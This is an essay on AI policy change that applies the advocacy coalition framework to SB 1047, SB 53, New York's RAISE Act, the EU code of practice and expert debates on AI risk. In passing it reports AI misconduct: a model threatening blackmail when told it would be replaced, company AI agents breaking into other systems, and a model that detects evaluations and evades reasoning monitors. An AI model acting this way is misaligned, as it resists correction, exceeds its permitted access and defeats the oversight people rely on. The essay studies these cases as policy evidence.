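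Unlike Oregon's accord, this deal followed two shocks, the loss of irrigation water and the death of the fish. The parties had also negotiated for years and had a great deal of shared science. But the water agreement needed Congress to authorise it and provide much of the money. Many Republicans in the House of Representatives opposed removing dams, and some local opponents, including the county where three of the dams stood, lobbied against the package. Congress never passed the necessary law, and the agreement expired at the end of 2015.

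The missing condition was inclusion. The signatories had not reached agreement with everyone whose consent they needed, and members of Congress from other parts of the country could let the deal die without being hurt by the stalemate. Oregon's negotiators were in a better position because their own legislature had set up the talks and, according to the Private Forest Accord report, the two federal agencies that will decide on the permit gave guidance during the negotiations. The agencies' guidance doesn't commit them to approving the permit.

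The fate of the Klamath dams supports this explanation. In 2016 the dams' owner, the two states and the federal government amended the companion agreement so that dam removal needed approval from a federal energy regulator instead of Congress. The regulator approved it in 2022, and contractors removed the last of the four dams in 2024. The water agreement between the farmers and the tribes could not bypass Congress in this way.

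## Has AI policy changed substantially without a disaster?

It has, though most of the change is substantial only by a modest standard. In 2024 and 2025, the European Union, California and New York each enacted binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and no AI disaster preceded them. The European rules give public authorities power over individual models. The state laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them, and in both states the governor's veto power helped opponents remove stronger provisions.

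### A test for major change

Before these laws, AI safety policy for the most advanced models relied on companies' promises, which no government could fine them for breaking. Leading companies promised the American government in 2023, and governments meeting in Seoul in 2024, that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities and manage the risks.

A change reaches the policy core if a government takes over a decision that companies used to make for themselves. A law meets a weak version of this test if it creates binding duties by requiring companies to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It meets a strong version if it creates public power over how much risk is acceptable, by letting an authority set the safety standard or stop a company from training or releasing a model. New research budgets and advisory bodies do not meet either version.

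Under this test, a first law counts as a change, because leaving safety to the companies was also a policy. One can then ask what prompted each law that passes.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models take safety measures before training, and it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it that August.

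According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that eight of California's members of Congress had also written to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a law based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role. So Newsom already publicly accepted that the state should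 act on catastrophic risk before any disaster, and his stated disagreement was about how it should do so.

### The working group and SB 53

Newsom then asked three people to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on June 17.

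The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check those disclosures. The main tools were published safety information, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report took no position on any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues also argued that evidence includes more than past harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. The researchers found that evidence of risks from biological weapons and from loss of control had grown since the veto, and even since their March draft. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and companies were reporting that their next models might cross the danger thresholds the companies had set.

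Wiener had meanwhile started again with a smaller bill, SB 53. It was at first largely about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On July 9, 2025, three weeks after the final report, he added transparency requirements for the largest companies. He credited the working group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

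The July version was the strongest, with independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. An Assembly committee weakened the bill on August 29, and legislators made dozens of further changes by September 5. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
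|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million | Models above the same computing threshold, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety measures | Required before training, including the ability to shut the model down | Whatever the company sets out in its own published framework, which it must follow |
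| Release | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the company publishes a transparency report |
| Outside checks | A state board, independent audits, and access for the attorney general to unredacted records | Reports of critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and no audits |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

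For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum fines under SB 1047 would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

SB 53 meets the weak version of the test. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue them if they don't. Senator Scott Wiener's office said this codifies the companies' voluntary commitments. SB 1047 would have met the strong version, but SB 53 does not, because it doesn't let the state reject a plan or stop a release.

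### Who changed position?

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it didn't address the main objection in his veto of SB 1047. It kept the computing threshold and added one based on revenue, so it still selected models by size. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against using company size, because small developers can also build risky models. SB 53 did, however, require less of the companies it covered.

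Anthropic moved from qualified comments on SB 1047 to open support for SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the company welcomed disclosure rules in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It added that it and several rivals already did most of what the bill required, and that a law would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. A company doesn't need to change its beliefs to support a law that binds its rivals and requires little new work from it.

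OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. It did not call for a stronger SB 53 until August 2026, after its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

The trade associations softened less. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third industry group thanked Wiener for his amendments but still opposed the bill unless he made more. The committee's analysis lists nine organisations opposing the bill, compared with the 165 that had registered against SB 1047, though this bill also contained much less to oppose.

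Wiener gave up the most. The committee's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". But he still believed in the original bill and was defending it in 2026.

### Learning, bargaining or a weaker bill?

SB 53 was mainly a weaker version of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Wiener reached it by bargaining, because Newsom could veto the new bill too. Learning helped shape and justify it.

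The changes to the bill are the best evidence of bargaining. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and gives more than a dozen examples. Legislators removed the audits, although the working group had recommended third-party assessment. They also cut the maximum fine by 90% and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises another late change, which restricted who qualified for protection. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors.

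Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that these changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. His staff could not say who had asked for which edit. If new evidence had prompted the amendments, someone should have been able to identify it.

Still, this wasn't a negotiated agreement like Oregon's forest accord. The opposing sides never signed anything, and much of the industry withheld its consent. The companies also didn't face a hurting stalemate. If the talks failed, they could hope for another veto, while Wiener would have had no law after two years of work. The bargaining model predicts only a small concession from a side that can accept failed talks.

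There is some evidence of learning too. The committee's case for the bill relied heavily on experiments. In one, researchers told an AI model that it would be replaced, and the model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. Legislators could treat such results as a warning without waiting for an accident. Both sides also cited the working group's report, Anthropic in support of the bill and the trade associations against the revenue threshold. Both may have respected the report, or each may only have found something useful in it.

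Wiener probably learned about strategy, specifically what Newsom would sign. It is harder to find anyone who changed a policy core belief. Newsom had already accepted the need for early action in his veto message, and the legislature had passed a stronger bill in 2024. The working group may have mattered most because it let Newsom sign an AI safety bill after vetoing another, without appearing to reverse himself. In Weible's terms, that would be a political use of expertise.

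The prospect of a disaster was also part of the argument. At a hearing on September 11, 2025, Wiener told a Republican colleague that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could crush innovation. This resembles Zartman's account of South Africa, where the parties negotiated because they expected a catastrophe. But the prospect of a catastrophe puts less pressure on a company that considers it unlikely.

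### Where California's law stands

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. At a hearing that August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. State officials said at the same hearing that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents had not met the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI now wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

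California went further on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organisations and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. These laws mainly regulate the auditors. Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The original SB 53 can count as change without a shock, but these later steps can't because they followed the break-in.

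### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have met the strong test. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, the bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

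Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's act in December 2025 only on condition that legislators amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. That September, the San Francisco Public Press had suggested that the bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's, but the agreed amendment replaced much of the text with language close to SB 53. It also dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee the companies. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

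This was open bargaining, but between a governor and a legislature. Hochul could veto the bill, so legislators had to choose between a weaker law and probably none. There is little sign that either side persuaded the other, or that an accident prompted the deal. California's law probably made the deal easier, because companies could ask New York for the same rules and Hochul could present a weaker bill as a common standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since become the third state with such a law.

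### The European code of practice

The European Union went further than any American state. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act passes the strong test because it gives a public body this power over release.

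The code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047, chaired the groups that drafted it. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts between September 2024 and July 10, 2025, when the final text was published.

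The process met several of Sabatier and Weible's conditions for an agreement, including neutral leadership, broad membership and repeated meetings, but it had no consensus rule. The chairs decided what to write, and a company that disliked the result could refuse to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that they do.

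The code was therefore not the major change, because its drafters were filling in the details of an existing law, as the American committees that negotiated regulations had done. The law also set their deadline. Developers' duties would begin on August 2, 2025, with or without a code, so companies could not keep the old arrangement by leaving the talks. The Swiss cycle of farm reform put similar pressure on farmers.

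The important bargain came earlier, in December 2023. The month before, France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise kept the binding duties and let a code spell them out. Under the act, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026. It has barely had time to use this power, which may turn out weaker in practice than it looks in the text.

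### Anthropic's training delay

Companies can also change course on their own. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. This looks like the kind of foresight that is hard to explain with the advocacy coalition framework.

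But the delay is company policy. No government decided on it, Anthropic can end it at any time, and rivals don't have to wait. The effect may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

Amodei's statement also doesn't rule out the influence of earlier events. Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised access by its own models a few months before, soon after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. That summer's incidents could have contributed to the decision even if no single event triggered it.

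Company policy can become partly public policy under SB 53. If a large developer writes a commitment to pause into its published framework, the attorney general can seek a fine when the company breaks it. But the company can remove the commitment if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

### Do the American laws leave the policy core intact?

Critics of SB 53 make a good case that it changed little of importance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap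 Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

Another weakness is that a company's legal duties are only as demanding as the framework it writes. Precise promises give the attorney general more to enforce than vague ones, so the law could discourage the ambitious commitments it was meant to secure.

Defenders reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, calls the law a first step that should generate evidence for later policy. Several of the people who wrote it had also worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law, so they are hardly neutral, but the argument is reasonable. A series of small laws could eventually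 move the power to decide from companies to the state, much as repeated limits on pumping could end a policy of putting farms first.

The first law could also make later ones harder to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. If that becomes what people accept as AI regulation, a legislator who wants licences or a power to stop releases will have to overturn an established policy. So far, California has strengthened its approach only after an incident, not in response to anything companies disclosed under SB 53.

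On balance, California and New York changed the legal status of AI safety without changing who decides how much risk to take. That is probably not a major policy change under a strict reading of the framework's test, though it could be under a looser one.

### Was ChatGPT a shock?

The EU's AI Act is more clearly a major change, but a shock may have contributed to it. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 with no special rules for general-purpose models. Member states were already discussing such rules in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Within months AI was a leading political subject, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added much stronger rules for these models. ChatGPT very likely affected what the final law required.

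It fits the framework's categories badly. It wasn't external, because it was the product of a company that AI policy was supposed to govern. It also wasn't a typical internal shock, because those usually discredit someone and it was a commercial success. A better description might be that it turned a small specialist field into a political subsystem, as a disruptive technology can. But as shocks do in the theory, it drew public attention and brought in new participants, and it made it easier for people who had warned about AI for years to get a hearing.

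ChatGPT's release explains less about California. It came 22 months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and 34 months before he signed SB 53, so it can't by itself account for the different outcomes. The contents of the two bills explain more of the difference. At most, ChatGPT's release was a necessary background condition for both.

The 2024 presidential election is another possible external shock. Newsom's veto message had cited federal work on AI safety as one of the efforts already under way, but Donald Trump's new administration then rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. When Newsom signed SB 53, he stressed the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The change in Washington may have strengthened his reasons to act. But the same governor and senator held office in California throughout, and the state already had the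 authority to pass such a law.

These cases show that governments can adopt binding rules for AI before it causes a disaster. But almost all policy on advanced AI models dates from after ChatGPT, so the cases can't show whether governments would have acted without a sudden rise in public attention.

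## Are the conditions for learning present in AI policy?

The conditions for learning are only partly present in AI policy. Specialists who disagree about AI risk can explain one another's arguments, and some of them have endorsed the same policies. But election campaigns have made the dispute more hostile, and AI companies control much of the best evidence. In the most direct experiment so far, two months of discussion barely changed either side's estimate of the danger.

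The sides in AI policy are less settled than California's farmers and environmentalists. One camp worries about catastrophe and wants binding safeguards. Another wants light regulation, partly to keep the United States ahead of China. A third thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from more immediate harms. Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate that September.

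### The level of conflict

Opponents should learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, but conflict over AI has been fierce in American elections. Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

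*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. A legislator watching that race might conclude that writing an AI bill will bring millions of dollars in attack ads, and that kind of memory contributes to a devil shift.

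The networks fought less after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, presumably to win friends in the next Congress. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In Congress, some proposals leave little room for small concessions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. The act proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.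 A company whose stated goal is to build such systems couldn't accept the ban as a small concession.

Still, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, so it does not simply set critics against the industry. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, which puts him at odds with Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk. People who are allies on one question and opponents on another have more reason to keep talking.

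The only signs of a devil shift are in public rhetoric. Sanders and Casar promised in their announcement to stop "AI oligarchs", according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). On the other side, prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the work of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, as "doomerism" that would help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a survey of how the two sides see each other's power and motives.

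So conflict in election campaigns and in Congress is probably too high for much learning. It looks closer to moderate among specialists, who have several times chosen to spend weeks working with people they disagree with.

### Facts, forecasts or values?

Learning should also be easier when the sides can concede a point without giving up a core belief. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes and 26% forecasts, while only 19% concerned current facts and 11% values.

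The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can bear on both of these questions, but not on whether farms matter more than rivers.

This is encouraging, but the disagreement still concerns a policy core belief rather than a secondary one. The advocacy coalition framework classes the seriousness of a subsystem's problem as policy core, even though it is partly a factual matter. Podcast guests are also not a sample of the people who make AI policy. Koçak and colleagues themselves warn that disputes over causes and forecasts may harden into conflicts over identity and values.

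### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a worldwide professional forum on AI risk. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by some thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The experts controlled the text, which reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

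The report is prestigious, and sceptics participated more than one might expect. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence will soon transform society, both contributed to the first edition, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. But a literature review can record a disagreement without settling it, or even identifying what evidence would settle it.

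Independence is harder to judge. The British government provides the secretariat, so no company pays for the findings. But sceptics may doubt that the chair, Bengio, is neutral, because he supported SB 1047 and in October 2026 urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026, and a forum can't force opponents to attend if the most important government feels free to stay away.

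### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A newer arrangement puts outside experts inside the companies. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

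METR has been willing to contradict its host. In November it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may have influenced that conclusion, though Anthropic said it based the conclusion on expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones.

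The redactions are a bigger problem for learning between coalitions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. But sceptics have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check that evidence, and the main purpose of a professional forum is to let participants scrutinise evidence together.

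Evaluators also need company staff to speak frankly with them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, which they dispute. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but employees who believe the researchers will be more careful about admitting a weakness to an evaluator.

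These arrangements are closer to audits than to forums. The evaluators mostly specialise in AI safety, and no expert from the opposing camp works with them to challenge their methods. They could still supply evidence to a proper forum if the companies released more of it.

### What can the two sides measure?

The speed of AI progress is fairly measurable. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Opponents can dispute the method, but they can also repeat much of this kind of testing on models the public can use.

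The two camps disagree more about what to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which concerned well-specified tasks. If both camps accepted both kinds of test, they would have the common methods that Weible considers important for learning.

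The chance of catastrophe is much harder to study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a panel of experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. On a similar question, estimates from four leading AI models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The institute also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is more than ten times the experts' figure even though extinction is a worse outcome than the one they considered.

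Part of the gap may come from how people turn ignorance into a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The known star supports a "belief" of 1/6 in rolling a star. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. A cautious person might quote 4/6 and a sceptic 1/6, although they know the same things about the die. Reporting both figures would show how much of their dispute comes from missing evidence.

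The condition about data is therefore present for AI capabilities but mostly absent for catastrophe, which matters more to the coalitions' core beliefs.

### AI systems that recognise tests

AI falls between natural systems and strategic social systems, which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought were harder to learn about. Researchers can run the same experiment on a model thousands of times, which they can't do with an irrigation district. But some models now behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

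This makes a reassuring result less informative. Suppose people start with a 20% estimate that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would detect that ability 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

If the model often recognises the test and hides the ability, so that the test detects it only 30% of the time, the chance after a clean result is

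(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

Two camps that disagree about how often models hide their abilities can therefore move further apart after seeing the same clean test result, even if both reason correctly. A result that shows dangerous behaviour doesn't have this weakness, which may be one reason such demonstrations persuade people more than passed tests do. AI policy meets this condition poorly, and the problem is getting worse as models become better at recognising tests.

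### Two months of debate about AI risk

The most direct evidence on cross-coalition learning comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024) describes 22 people who spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

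| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

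An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Six of its members lowered their own estimates, but three of the six credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4, so these three had learned at least as much from the news as from the sceptics.

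Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but they held different basic assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans.

The researchers also asked the groups to find "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could mean that they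 trust their peers' judgment, but it is also how coalition members would be expected to behave.

The experiment is clearly a limited test of the framework because it met few of Sabatier and Zafonte's rules for a professional forum. A forum that met more of them might have had more effect. The experiment lasted two months rather than a year and included no neutral group. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in AI risk, was the only funder, and its staff helped recruit the concerned participants. Nothing depended on the outcome, so neither side was trying to escape a stalemate.

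But an earlier tournament had a similar result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Researchers in other fields often hold on to their theories too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

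The groups in the AI experiment were closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The two groups also gave similar odds of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Opponents like these might support the same precautions without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

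### Agreement between rival forecasters

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written a rival account of AI's future. *AI 2027*, which the first three wrote with others, describes a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

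In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values, that current AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They called for mandatory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These proposals are more demanding than SB 53, which does not require audits.

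It is unclear how much of this was learning. Some of the group had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 that set out to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find hardly any. They may have discovered an agreement that already existed. The *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything humans can from 2028–2031 to 2030–2035, but they attributed the change to events and improvements in their forecasting model, not to Narayanan and Kapoor.

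The two camps kept their larger beliefs. Two months before the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The agreement resembles the Swiss deal on farm payments, in which organisations with different core beliefs supported the same instruments. The statement is good evidence that opposing experts can produce a common policy programme, but five writers can't commit a coalition to that programme.

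The position Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took in November 2026 shows a modest further shift. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and have made measuring recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research) their first research question. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier explained, in a passage the joint statement quotes, why they did not discuss recursive self-improvement much.

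Kapoor and colleagues have changed their core view less. The original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, already counted transformative technologies such as electricity as "normal". They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they want society's resilience to become a central defence against AI risks. They have changed what they study and how much weight they give to a possibility they doubt, roughly as the framework predicts for secondary beliefs.

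### Who acts as a broker?

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, brokered the joint statement. He brought the five other authors together and wrote the first draft from his conversations with them. CSET hosted the workshop that preceded the statement. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, are attempting something similar. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarised arguments about advanced AI into concrete strategies.

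None of these people can make policy. To turn evidence into policy, a broker needs authority or access to someone who has it. California's working group had that access because the governor had asked for its advice. Rishi Bommasani helped write the group's report and has now joined two prominent sceptics of rapid transformation, so he is well placed to carry ideas between the groups, though he and his new colleagues also have their own position to promote. There are therefore brokers among the experts, and for a time there were brokers in California, but no federal official is an obvious candidate for the role.

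### Are beliefs still open?

People who are new to the subject still change their minds easily. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

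This is weak evidence because the audience had chosen to attend, only 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys, and the speaker helped write the study. Soares also presented one side's case, although Kestin raised objections on stage. The result shows that newcomers are open to persuasion, which is different from learning between coalitions. An equally good speaker from the other side might have shifted their views in the opposite direction.

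Specialists respond more to events than to opponents. Both the experts and the superforecasters on a regular panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But the gap between the two groups may stay the same if both move in the same direction.

New participants are also still joining the AI policy debate. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence warning titled "We Must Act Now" (Görgen, 2026, *The world must decide how to govern AI*). Many economists and legislators have not yet committed to a coalition, and they are probably the best audience for new evidence.

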